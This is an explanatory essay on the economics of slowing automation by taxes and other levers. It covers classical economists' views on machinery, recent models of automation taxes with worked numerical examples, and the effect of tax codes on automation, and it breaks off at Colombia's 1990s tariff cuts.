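# Slowing the automation of work on purpose: taxes and other levers, the historical record and the cost of delay

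## What does it mean to slow automation, and who first proposed it?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Employers automate mainly to save money, and some of the saving usually reaches customers as lower prices. Workers may lose their jobs or keep them on worse pay, which economists call displacement. For centuries, governments, unions and crowds have tried to protect these workers by slowing automation. They have banned, taxed and smashed machines, and bargained over how many workers an employer must keep. Artificial intelligence has revived the idea, and recent proposals include a "token tax" on the units of text or data that an AI model processes.

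A pacing policy is any measure meant to change how fast firms adopt a technology. It helps to ask separately whether firms adopted the technology more slowly, whether workers ended up better off, and what everyone else lost, because the answers can differ. For example, a tax on looms may reduce the number of looms in a country but still leave its weavers poorer if the mill owners move abroad.

### Invention, adoption and the endpoint

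Some people who want to slow automation want to slow invention, so that machines arrive later or improve less quickly. Others want to slow adoption, meaning firms' use of machines that already exist. Still others want a lower endpoint, with machines doing less of the work even in the long run. A law that bans driverless lorries until 2040 changes the pace of automation, while one that permanently requires a driver in every cab changes the endpoint. The distinction is less firm in politics, because legislatures repeal permanent laws and renew temporary ones.

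In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), the economists Lehr and Restrepo conclude that slowing invention costs more than slowing adoption. In their model, a worker earns no more for a task than a machine would cost to do it, including any tax. If a machine can do for $80 a task that paid a worker $100, the worker's pay drops to $80. A 10% tax raises the machine's price to $88, and the worker's pay rises to $88 too. Slower invention that left the machine costing $88 would protect the worker just as well, but each task done by machine would then use up $88 of resources. Under the tax, it uses up $80, and the government collects $8 that it can return to the public.

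The tax causes some waste because it keeps some people on tasks that a machine could do more cheaply. A small tax wastes little, since it affects only tasks where the machine is slightly cheaper. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that once a government has set the right tax, faster technical progress is always welcome. Without a tax, faster progress could in theory help or hurt. When they fitted their model to two American cases, the automation of routine jobs and the rise of Chinese imports, they found no gain from slower progress in either. They assume that the tax doesn't affect how fast technology improves. But a tax that cut robot sales for a decade might well discourage people from designing better robots, which would make it harder to slow automation without also slowing technical progress.

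### The path of adoption

Firms rarely all adopt a new machine at once. A few go first, often those with high wages or a lot of repetitive work. Then the price falls, suppliers and staff learn how to use it, and much of the industry follows within a short time. The remaining firms, which are small or have work that suits the machine badly, take longer. A graph of the share of firms using the machine over time therefore looks like a stretched S, with job losses concentrated in the steep middle.

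An invented example shows the effect of stretching the S. An occupation has 100,000 workers, all of whose jobs will eventually disappear. On a fast path this takes five years, with 10,000 jobs lost in the first year, then 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. On a slow path it takes fifteen. Losses are 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 in the first three years, then rise by 2,000 a year to 14,000 in the eighth year, and fall back in the same way. On either path, 5% of the people still in the occupation retire or leave voluntarily each year, and employers use those departures to cut jobs before they dismiss anybody. Reducing a workforce by not replacing people who leave is called attrition.

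| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the last job goes | 5 | 15 |
| Jobs lost in the worst year | 40,000 | 14,000 |
| Jobs lost through attrition, in total | 15,000 | 32,000 |
| Dismissals, in total | 85,000 | 68,000 |
| Dismissals in the worst year | 36,500 | 11,000 |

Both paths end with no jobs. The slow path's worst year has less than a third as many dismissals as the fast path's, so far fewer people are looking for the same vacancies at the same time. Total dismissals are only a fifth lower, because ordinary departures cannot empty an occupation in fifteen years. To spare most workers from dismissal, a pacing policy would need an even longer path or a workforce already close to retirement. Delay also costs employers money. At the end of year five, those on the slow path are still paying 79,000 people for work that machines do entirely on the fast path.

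### The levers

Governments and unions have used or proposed at least seven kinds of measure.

- A tax on buying or using a machine makes it dearer, so some firms wait or keep their staff.
- Withdrawing a tax break has a similar effect. Many governments let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit, and a smaller deduction makes the equipment more expensive to own.
- An import duty raises the price of foreign machines, which matters most in a country that builds few of its own.
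- A ban forbids a machine, and a quota limits how many firms may install or how much they may make with it.
- A staffing rule sets a minimum number of people for a task and so removes much of the saving from automating it.
- In a union agreement, workers accept new machines in return for something they want, such as a promise that jobs will go only by attrition.
- A closure timetable gives the dates on which mines or plants will shut, so that workers and towns know how long they have.

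Taxes and duties slow automation by making it more expensive. The firms that would save the most by automating pay and go ahead, which raises some money for the government. A ban stops those firms too, so it is more certain to work but also more wasteful. Most of these measures can be temporary or permanent, and whether a measure changes the pace of automation or its endpoint depends largely on whether it expires. All seven measures act on users of machines and affect inventors only indirectly, by shrinking the market for their inventions.

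### Why pace could matter to a worker

The speed of automation matters because dismissed workers usually need a long time to move into equally good jobs. They have to learn a new skill, find an employer who will hire a beginner, and perhaps move house, while still paying rent. Their savings and credit can run out before they earn well again, because few banks would lend against the promise of good pay in ten years. Slower automation gives people more time to change occupation before their work disappears, and lets more of them finish their careers where they are.

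Lehr and Restrepo build on two measurements of the losses. The economist Matias Cortes followed Americans who in 1985 held routine jobs, the kind that machines can most easily take over. By 2007 their wages had fallen 16% relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. David Autor and co-authors found that between 1992 and 2007 the average worker in industries facing competition from Chinese imports lost a total of half a year's earnings, measured at the 1990 level, compared with workers in industries that did not face it. That comes to about 3% of a year's pay for each year of the period, but this average combines people who lost little with people who lost their jobs.

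Both figures measure gaps between groups, so a 16% relative decline does not necessarily mean that anyone's pay fell by 16%. The second figure concerns trade, which resembles automation in that a cheaper way of getting the product undercuts the worker. Neither figure isolates the effect of speed, because each compares affected workers with unaffected workers at the single speed at which the change occurred.

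In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the effect of speed depends mainly on the reallocation rate, the share of workers in a disrupted occupation who move to another one each year. They inferred a rate of 2.7% for routine jobs and 1.8% for the industries facing Chinese imports from the size and persistence of the losses. If a fraction α of the remaining workers leaves each year, the share still there after *t* years is e^(−α*t*). At 2.7%, 87% of the original workers remain after five years and 67% after fifteen, and it takes about 26 years for half to leave. Even the fifteen-year path in the example above is fast compared with these rates.

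They estimate that routine workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recovered only by 2025, when someone who was 25 at the start would have been 65. They put these workers' lifetime welfare loss at between 1% and 3%, depending on how well people could borrow and share the risk of being among the last to find other work. Their calculations also account for the possibility that protection may weaken the reason to leave. Workers whose pay is propped up by a tax may put off retraining and go through a slow decline they could have avoided.

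### Sismondi, Ricardo and Mill on machinery

Economists began to argue about automation in the 1810s, the decade when the Luddites were breaking textile machines in England. The Swiss writer J. C. L. Simonde de Sismondi took the workers' side early. In his encyclopaedia article *Political Economy* (dated 1815 in some editions, but 1817 by Pascal Bridel of the University of Lausanne), he argued that a machine's effect on workers depends on the market for its product. If a machine makes stockings cheap enough for people who never wore them before, sales grow and the trade keeps its workers, but if everybody already has stockings, a frame that does the work of a hundred knitters "would be a national misfortune".

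Sismondi supported this with a calculation. A hundred thousand women knit ten million pairs of stockings a year, which sell at five shillings a pair for £2.5 million. After a fifth is deducted for raw material, £20 remains for each woman. With knitting frames, 1,000 workers make the same number of pairs and sell them for a tenth less. This saves customers £250,000, enough to support 12,500 of the women who lost their work. But Sismondi thought customers would keep paying five shillings and buy slightly finer stockings, which would employ a hundred more people. Another hundred would build and mend the frames, so 1,200 workers in total would replace the 100,000 women.

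The sum leaves out where most of the money goes. At £20 a head, 1,200 workers cost £24,000, while customers who still pay five shillings a pair spend £2 million beyond the cost of the raw material. Whoever receives the other £1.98 million or so will spend it or lend it, which also employs people. Sismondi replied that one rich manufacturer's luxuries support less industry than the ordinary purchases of a hundred modest households. That may be so, but it would not account for £1.98 million. He was also wrong to think that the world's markets were full.

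Sismondi at first wanted governments only to stop offering bounties for labour-saving inventions to prop up failing trades, which in modern terms means withdrawing a subsidy. In his later *New Principles of Political Economy* he went further and suggested that governments perhaps had a duty to slow the growth of wealth in order to regulate it, which is in effect a pacing policy. Vladimir Lenin called Sismondi's test for useful machines "a petty-bourgeois utopia", and Sismondi indeed gave legislators no way to tell when a market was full.

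The English economist David Ricardo had long believed that machines benefited every class, but he partly retracted this in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He imagined a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000 a year, of which £2,000 is profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. But after he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 remains for next year's wages, and he can employ fewer than half as many workers as before. His business may then produce £7,500 a year instead of £15,000, but he has no reason to mind because his profit is still £2,000.

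Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machines harmed them were not simply prejudiced. Capitalists look at profit, but workers live off total output, and a machine can raise profit while lowering output. Modern models in which firms automate too fast lead to a similar conclusion for different reasons. Ricardo's example assumes that wages are paid from a stock saved up beforehand, an idea economists have since dropped. His follower John Ramsay McCulloch disputed the argument in 1830, saying that machinery sometimes forced workers to change their employment but usually increased the demand for labour.

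Ricardo still did not favour slowing the adoption of machinery. He had assumed a sudden discovery to make the principle clear. Real discoveries, he wrote, were gradual and mostly drew on new savings rather than money already used for wages. He also warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad. A machine at home reduces the demand for labour but still needs people to build and run it, whereas capital sent abroad employs nobody at home. The warning applies most to one country acting alone in an industry that can relocate, and less where several countries act together or where the work has to be done on the spot, as in a port or a hospital.

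Ricardo and Sismondi argued the matter in person at Geneva, not long before Ricardo died. According to a biographical notice printed with Sismondi's *Political Economy and the Philosophy of Government*, Sismondi cried out, "What, is wealth then everything! are men absolutely nothing!" Ricardo had by then already conceded in print that machines could impoverish workers. They still disagreed about whether a government could do anything about it without making things worse.

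John Stuart Mill came closest to a rule for slowing automation. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he accepted that investment in machines or land improvement could leave less money for wages. His example, much like Ricardo's, was a farmer who spends half his capital on improving his land and afterwards needs half as many labourers. Mill argued that the farmer's extra profit, if he saved it, would rebuild the lost wage fund "in a few years". In Mill's figures, the fund loses 1,000 quarters of corn and the extra profit is 100 quarters a year, so rebuilding it would take ten years, or fewer if the savings themselves earn a profit.

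Mill wrote that if machinery ever advanced fast enough to seriously damage the funds that paid wages, legislators ought to "take measures for moderating its rapidity", but he didn't name any measures. He thought the danger remote because improvements came in slowly and drew on each year's new savings. His closest example was the railway boom of 1845. If companies had built every line that Parliament approved, in the time allowed, they would most likely have drained the funds that paid wages elsewhere, but it was too difficult to divert so much capital so fast.

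Mill attached that duty only to a fall in the funds for labour as a whole. He knew that improvements nearly always put some group out of work even when total employment held up, and he wrote that there could be no "more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than those people. He did not say whether care meant slower machines, poor relief or help in finding other work. Lehr and Restrepo deal with this group in an economy whose total output is rising, and recommend for it the remedy that Mill reserved for a general fall in the demand for labour.

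## Why might firms automate too fast?

### The default view

Economists usually assume that a firm automates a task when that saves money, and that the saving makes the whole economy richer. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and a machine can do it for $80. In a labour market that works well, the worker earns $100 because another employer would pay about as much. If the firm buys the machine, the task still gets done, the machine uses up $80 of resources, and the worker can produce something worth $100 elsewhere. Total output rises by $20. The worker may still lose, for instance through months without pay, but the winners gain more than the losers lose and could in principle compensate them. According to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), many economists think firms should adopt the machines and governments should deal with the damage through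 redistribution, education and training.

A government may want to slow automation because it cares more about displaced workers than about total output. That is an argument about fairness, and people can accept it without thinking that firms have made a mistake. Anyone who claims that slower automation would make the whole economy better off has to show that the firm's costs differ from society's. They usually differ because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision.

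Some workers earn more than they could anywhere else, because of a strong union or a generous employer, and firms can gain by replacing them even when the economy loses. If a worker paid $100 could produce only $75 elsewhere, replacing them with an $80 machine saves the firm $20 but makes the economy $5 poorer. Research reported by MIT News (Dizikes, 2026) found that American firms since 1980 have often automated to replace workers who earn such a premium, rather than where machines would raise productivity most. Automating beginners' jobs can also make the economy poorer, because people learn in them. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show in a model that automating junior tasks lowers long-run output if the machines are only just worth buying. People then earn less when young and more when old, so fewer of them choose careers that require long experience.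 Much better machines raise output in the same model. Fast automation could also overcrowd retraining programmes.

The arguments most directly relevant to a tax are that some workers cannot borrow, that firms collectively lose customers when they automate, and that the tax code makes machines artificially cheap.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast because displaced workers lose income when they can least afford to. In their model, machines lower pay in the occupations that firms can automate, and workers there can only occasionally move to another occupation. Those who move may spend a few months unemployed or retraining, and afterwards they are permanently 18% less productive because some of their skills are no use in the new job. Displaced workers' incomes therefore fall sharply at first and then partly recover.

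The model assumes that nobody can borrow against higher future pay, which exaggerates a real difficulty. Displaced workers who have run out of savings have to cut their spending, so an extra dollar this year is worth much more to them than one later. Firms, however, compare present and future dollars at the market interest rate, which is set by people who have savings and don't urgently need the money now.

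Suppose delaying a machine would give a displaced worker an extra $1,000 this year but cost them $1,200 in five years. At an interest rate of 2%, the later loss is worth $1,087 today, so the delay would leave the worker $87 worse off. But a worker who is behind on the rent might be willing to borrow at 10%. At that rate the later loss is worth only $745 today, so the delay would leave them $255 better off. If a bank would lend to this worker at 2%, the two calculations would agree and there would be no reason to delay the machine.

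Economists do not usually count a fall in wages as waste, because employers or customers gain what workers lose. With automation, the gains and losses may be equal in dollars, but they come at different times, and those who gain and those who lose disagree about how much the timing matters. A firm has no reason to consider this, since its owners are seldom the people it displaces. The richest 10% of American households hold close to 90% of company shares.

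Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else, but only by both taxing automation and discouraging some of those workers from moving to other occupations. The tax props up pay in the threatened occupations, and discouraging moves protects wages in the occupations the workers would have entered. With the tax alone, some people lose. The reason for the tax disappears once workers have finished moving, so the tax should fall to zero in the long run. It slows automation without changing how much eventually takes place.

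To quantify this, they fitted a larger model to the United States from 1980, when routine occupations employed 56% of workers. They measured the speed of automation by its half-life, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level. The half-life was 16 years when left to the market and 22 years at the best pace. A tax on investment in automation would produce that slower pace if it started at about 5%, rose to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and fell to roughly zero by year 25.

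Some accounts of this research give much more dramatic figures, which come from an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022).

| | Working paper, 2022 | Published article, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life with no tax | 20 years | 16 years |
| Best half-life | about 47 years | 22 years |
| Total welfare gain | 3.8% | 0.20% |

Both versions favour slower automation, but the published gain is about a twentieth of the 2022 one. The model changed a great deal in between. The published version reproduces the wage gap that opened between routine and other jobs, and it assumes people are much less impatient. The 2022 gain also depended heavily on household savings, falling from 3.8% to 0.6% when households held more savings that they could easily spend.

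A welfare gain of 0.20% is equivalent to a permanent 0.20% rise in consumption, or $100 a year for somebody who spends $50,000 a year. Workers in automated occupations gain more, 0.80%, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, because firms are worth less and pay smaller dividends. Workers in automated occupations end up 1.58% worse off than the others without the tax and 0.60% worse off with it.

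Instead of slowing automation, a government could lend money to displaced workers who cannot borrow, or top up their wages. Beraja and Zorzi accept that sufficiently generous and well-aimed payments would work better than a tax, but they doubt that any government would make them. Giving displaced workers the same benefit as the tax would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. The American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports had a budget of $551 million in 2022, which would be worth $27.6 billion if Congress kept it up indefinitely. The government would also have to know who had lost income to automation, which is harder than taxing a machine.

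Most of the $1.1 trillion would move from some people to others rather than be lost to the economy, although raising it through taxes would discourage some work and investment. The automation tax also comes at the expense of other workers and later generations, but less visibly. The calculation is a good reason to think legislators would refuse to spend the money, but it doesn't show that spending it would be more wasteful than slowing automation.

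How far the argument applies to AI depends on which workers AI displaces and how quickly. Beraja and Zorzi expect it to apply best to robots, automated checkouts and driverless vehicles, which displace workers who have little saved. Language software tends to affect better-paid workers, such as lawyers, who can borrow more easily. Beraja and Zorzi also found that slowing automation is worth more when the wage gap opens faster than it did after 1980. The argument would therefore fit AI well if it rapidly displaced clerks and call-centre staff.

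### Firms that lose customers together

An employer who dismisses a hundred people saves their wages, but those people then spend less, mostly at other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that this leads competing firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits.

In the model, an industry consists of *N* identical firms, and each chooses what share *a* of its tasks to automate. Three things happen when a firm automates slightly more.

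- It saves *s* on each task, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- It pays *ka* to fit the AI into its operations. This cost rises with *a* because firms automate the easy tasks first.
- Spending on the industry's products falls by *ℓ* for each task, because the displaced worker has less to spend.

The *N* firms split sales equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only *ℓ*/*N* of revenue and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own costs, where *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *ka* = 0, or *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost revenue and stop where *s* − *ℓ* − *ka* = 0, or *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Each firm therefore automates *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* more when it decides alone.

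Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.30 per task, so *s* is 0.70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 0.70 on the industry's products, so *ℓ* is 0.35. If *k* is 1 and there are five firms, each firm loses only 0.07 of revenue for each task it automates, and it automates 63% of them. If the firms decided together, they would automate 35%. Automation raises each firm's profit by about 6% of its original wage bill at 35%, but by only about 2% at 63%. Workers' income falls by about 25% when firms automate 35% of tasks and by about 44% when they automate 63%, so firms and workers would both prefer less automation than they get.

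A firm that holds back alone gives up its own savings and still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers. An agreement among three of the five firms would bring those three down only to 49%, and each would profit by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose taxing each automated task by the amount of harm it does to the firm's rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the example, the tax is 0.28 per task, and each firm stops at 35%. They recommend spending the revenue on retraining, because workers who recover more of their income spend more, which allows a lower tax. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, the formula would give a negative tax, because firms would automate too slowly without a subsidy.

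A single firm with no competitors would bear all the lost sales and would choose to automate 35% without any tax. With a very large number of firms, the automated share rises to 70%. On this argument, excessive automation is most worrying in industries with many small competitors, and the largest AI users are less of a concern than one might expect.

The result depends heavily on how much of their pay workers spend on what their own industry sells. An assumption of half is far too high for almost any real industry. Call-centre workers, for example, buy hardly any call-centre services. If they spent 2% of their income on the industry's products, *ℓ* would be 0.014 and the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to about one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs anywhere reduce sales everywhere. But if the industry stands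 for the whole economy, it is much harder to assume that some of the money disappears.

In the basic version, the owners of firms spend none of their profits in the industry, so the money does leave it. Sismondi's sum about stockings has a similar problem, because he largely ignored the spending of whoever received most of the savings from the knitting frames. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also work out what happens if owners do spend. In the example, if owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. Their joint optimum would stay at 35%, so the gap would narrow but not close. Handing all the profits to the workers would have the same effect, since workers also spend half of what they receive.

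The assumption of fixed wages matters more. When many people lose their jobs, those who remain usually have to accept lower pay, which reduces the saving from automation. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.6, the same formulas would give 26% for competing firms and 9% for the joint optimum. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 17, but it would disappear only when wages got close to the cost of the AI. By then workers would be nearly as poor as if they had lost their jobs, so falling wages are a poor solution.

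A more basic problem is that 35% is the best share for the firms' combined profits, which is not the same as the best share for the public. In the basic model, the industry makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates. When spending falls, prices fall until everything sells, so displaced workers buy less and everybody else gets more for their money. Automation therefore reduces the firms' revenue without reducing the supply of goods, and firms that agreed to automate less to protect that revenue would be acting as a cartel. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede, when they discuss more productive AI, that their measure of welfare counts money and so misses what people gain from lower prices. Automation would waste resources if it left people idle who could have been producing something. Whether it does depends on how quickly they find other work, which the model takes as given.

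Governments and central banks can also replace lost spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income paid to everyone would not change the rate of automation. A fixed payment raises every firm's sales, but a firm that automates one more task still loses the same 0.07, so it still automates 63% of tasks. Other policies respond to weak demand. Central banks, which their model leaves out, cut interest rates when spending weakens, and many governments automatically pay out more in benefits when unemployment rises. If such policies replaced all the lost demand, *ℓ* would in effect be zero. Competing firms would then automate more than before, 70% of tasks, but firms that decided together would automate the same amount, so there would be no reason to tax automation on these grounds.

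Replacing demand is harder in practice. Central banks take a year or more to affect spending, and after 2008 several cut interest rates to about zero and still could not restore full employment for years. Lower rates also make it cheaper to finance machines. Governments can borrow and spend, but only as long as legislators and lenders allow it. Steady total spending does little for a displaced worker unless some of the money reaches that worker. Still, these are the standard remedies for weak demand from any cause, and a tax on automation would be worth considering for this purpose only if they had failed.

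Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits during mass layoffs would support their theory, because cheaper production normally raises profits and the fall would be hard to explain in any other way. They wrote in March 2026 that displacement was not yet large or fast enough for this to show, and described the problem as a weakness in the economy and not yet a crisis.

### A tax code that favours machines

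Even without a slump, and even if workers can borrow, taxes can lead firms to automate too fast. If a government taxes wages heavily and machines lightly, some firms will automate tasks that people could do at a lower true cost. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labour. For equipment and software, the effective rate was about 20% in 2000 and 10% in the 2010s, and it fell to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which are tax deductions for equipment.

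Suppose an employer pays $100 for a task, of which $30 goes in tax and $70 to a worker who wouldn't do it for less. A machine can do the task for $95, including $1 of tax, so the employer saves $5 by buying it. But the machine uses $94 of resources to replace time and effort that the worker valued at $70, so the economy loses $24. The loss falls on the government, which collects $29 less in tax, while the firm gains $5.

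The tax code causes a loss only to the extent that automation reduces the total number of people in work. If the worker in the example immediately found another job that paid $100 before tax, the economy would gain $6 from the machine. The loss is also limited to automation that saves firms little, which Acemoglu and his co-author Restrepo call "so-so automation". A machine that did the task for $40 would be worth having under any reasonable tax code.

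Using their estimates of how strongly people and investors respond to taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the United States should tax labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%, roughly the reverse of what it does now. Moving to those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who take jobs give up time they also value. At those rates, a separate tax on automation would be unnecessary, since firms would face the true costs of workers and machines.

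If Congress could not cut taxes on labour that far, the economists would add an automation tax, which would need to be about 10% if nothing else changed. They prefer this to taxing all capital more heavily, because that would also raise the price of machines in tasks where machines are clearly better, and of equipment that makes workers more productive. Their ideal automation tax would fall only on tasks where people still have an advantage. Those tasks are easy to define in a model, but a tax inspector would find it hard to apply the tax to software that performs many different tasks.

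Critics can reasonably question the estimates behind these rates. Many economists have concluded that governments should not tax capital at all in the long run, because people respond by saving and investing less. Acemoglu and colleagues disagree, partly because they assume the government must balance its budget at every date, and partly because they find that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labour. If capital responds much more, higher taxes on it would leave workers with fewer tools and lower pay. There is also some evidence that tax breaks for equipment create jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, which found that employment rose 2% more in American counties well placed to benefit from faster depreciation than in other counties, although wages didn't change.

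Even so, a gap as wide as the one between 5% and 25.5% is hard to defend on efficiency grounds alone. Unlike the borrowing problem, the gap will not go away as displaced workers find new occupations. It encourages too much automation for as long as the tax code stays as it is, so correcting it would reduce how much work is eventually automated as well as slow the pace.

Later tax law first narrowed the gap and then widened it again. The 2017 reform let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they bought it. For a firm that pays the 21% corporate tax, a $100,000 machine cuts that year's tax bill by $21,000, rather than by smaller amounts over several years. The same law lowered the share that firms could deduct immediately to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, permanently restored the full deduction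 for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, which they had been required to spread over five years since 2022.

The 2025 law did less to make workers cheaper. It kept the 2017 income tax rates and added temporary deductions for tips and overtime pay, but left the main payroll taxes alone. The effective tax on equipment is probably back near the 5% that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for the 2017 reform, while the tax on most people's work has hardly changed. Beraja and Zorzi point out that their argument does not require a new tax on machines where governments already subsidise them, because temporarily cutting the subsidy would also slow automation.

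## How high should an automation tax be, and when should it end?

### The rule against taxing production

Most economists would start from a rule against taxing machines. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should not tax the things firms buy from one another, such as robots, even if its other taxes discourage work. A robot tax makes some firms produce in a more expensive way, which leaves less for everybody to share. A government that wants to help people harmed by automation does better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can, then compensate those people by taxing whoever gains.

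The proof assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker at a separate rate, even when they earn the same. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, drop this assumption because real governments tax people by income. A clerk may earn $30,000 because software has pushed down clerical pay, and a consultant may earn the same amount by working two days a week. The tax office sees the same income for both, so any help it gives the clerk also goes to the consultant.

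This limits how generous a government can be. A routine worker who earns $20 an hour makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and an engineer who earns $80 an hour can make the same amount in ten hours. If the government pays a large supplement to everyone who makes $800 a week, some engineers will cut their hours to get it. If a robot tax raises the routine worker's pay to $22 an hour and lowers the engineer's to $77, the routine worker makes $880 a week, and the engineer has to work more than eleven hours to match it. Fewer engineers will then cut their hours, so the government can afford a larger supplement.

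The economist Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this can justify interfering with production. The justification holds only if the two kinds of worker do different work. If one hour of an engineer's time could always replace four hours of a clerk's, a robot tax could not change their relative pay and would only waste resources.

A government could instead try to identify displaced workers one by one, but Lehr and Restrepo describe that process as costly, noisy and subjective in the American programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. They cite an estimate that for every dollar of earnings lost to Chinese competition, payments from this programme rose by less than one cent, and all government payments, including disability and unemployment benefits, rose by about ten cents. Lehr and Restrepo agree that a government that could target payments accurately would have no reason to tax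 machines.

Even a justified automation tax should probably be low, because the help it gives workers grows roughly in proportion to the rate, while the waste it causes grows with the square of the rate. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% about doubles the support for wages and quadruples the waste.

### A tax that fades as workers leave

Lehr and Restrepo divide the economy into disrupted jobs, which machines can do, and undisrupted jobs, which they can't. Once firms have adopted a machine, the wage in a disrupted job equals the machine's cost including tax:

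wage = (1 + *τ*) / *A*

Here *τ* is the tax rate and *A* is the machine's productivity, scaled so that the wage was 1 before the machine arrived. Lehr and Restrepo assume that *A* rose to about 1.35 between 1986 and 2007, based on estimates of what firms save with industrial robots. Without a tax, the wage falls to 0.74. A 10% tax would hold it at 0.81. Early on, when *A* is 1.05, a 10% tax makes the machine more expensive than the worker, so no firm buys it and the wage stays at 1.

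With one disrupted occupation, the best tax at any moment is roughly three numbers multiplied together, plus a similar term for workers whose wages the machines raise:

- the wages of people still in the occupation, divided by firms' spending on the machines;
- how much more an extra dollar is worth to those people than to the average person;
- the percentage fall in their wage when firms use 1% more machines.

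Suppose, with invented figures, that the wage bill is twice the spending on machines, a dollar is worth 20% more to these workers, and 1% more machines lowers their wage by 0.2%. The tax is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. Some years later, half the workers have left and spending on machines has doubled, so the wage bill is half that spending. If nothing else has changed, the tax falls to 2%. It reaches zero when all the workers have left, because there are no wages left for it to support.

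Lehr and Restrepo fitted this model to the automation of routine clerical, sales, production and transport work in the United States. About 28% of workers started in disrupted jobs. Each year 2.7% of them moved to other work and another 2% retired, while new workers started in undisrupted jobs. At those rates, the number of workers in disrupted jobs halves in about fifteen years.

The best tax was 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, and it fell to 1% by 2020 in the scenario where it dropped fastest. The detailed results give a wider range of 7% to 16% for the early years, depending mostly on whether households could save, borrow and share the risk of being among the last to move out of declining occupations. If they could do none of these, the tax should be high and last a long time, because some unlucky people are stuck in those occupations for decades.

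If households can save and borrow, the tax should start high and fall quickly. It would keep machines out altogether for about five years while workers build up savings. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a new technology and promising to introduce it gradually starting six years later, so a government that could make such a promise would have little need for the tax.

The tax should also fall faster if it discourages people from retraining. A tax in the first few years does little to discourage retraining, since few workers expect to have moved by then. Expected pay ten or twenty years ahead matters much more to someone deciding whether to learn a new trade. In some of Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, the government should even subsidise machines by 2020, to give workers a stronger reason to leave their current trade before then.

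The tax improved the disrupted workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to eliminate their loss of 1% to 3%. It reduced everyone else's 8% gain by 1 to 2 points. Since the others outnumber the disrupted workers by more than two to one, their combined losses slightly exceed the disrupted workers' gains. The case for the tax therefore depends on believing that a dollar does more good to people who have less. Many people believe this, but it is a weaker claim than Beraja and Zorzi's that firms automate inefficiently fast.

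### Why worse machines are not a substitute

The same calculation of waste explains why Lehr and Restrepo prefer taxing machines to slowing their improvement. Suppose firms spend $1 billion a year on a type of machine and buy 1% fewer when the price rises by 1%. A 1% tax and a 1% loss of productivity both support wages by about 1%. The tax wastes about $50,000, which is half of 1% of 1% of the spending. The loss of productivity wastes about $10 million, because it affects every machine in use.

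Slower progress could still be better than doing nothing if displaced workers suffered badly enough, moved slowly enough, and faced most of the technological improvement at the start. To test this, Lehr and Restrepo simulated American automation with the technology improving at half the speed and no tax in place. Welfare fell by 0.42%. When they halved the speed of Chinese exporters' productivity growth instead, welfare fell by 0.05%. Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when a government has only limited taxes to share the gains.

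All of this assumes that the government knows what the technology will do. Limits on speed may be more useful when it doesn't. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a technology that people learn about privately, partly by expanding its use and partly by waiting. They show that a cap on how fast its use can grow, adjusted along the way, gives the best protection against the worst case. Because their argument is about uncertainty, it would apply even if the technology displaced nobody.

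### Colombia's tariff cut

A tariff protects workers much as an automation tax does, by making the alternative to their labour more expensive, so Lehr and Restrepo also used their model to study how fast a country should remove existing tariffs. In 1990 Colombia's effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, averaged about 75% on manufactured imports and were close to 120% on clothing and shoes. President César Gaviria's government at first planned to lower them gradually, but by 1992 it had cut most of them to about 25%.

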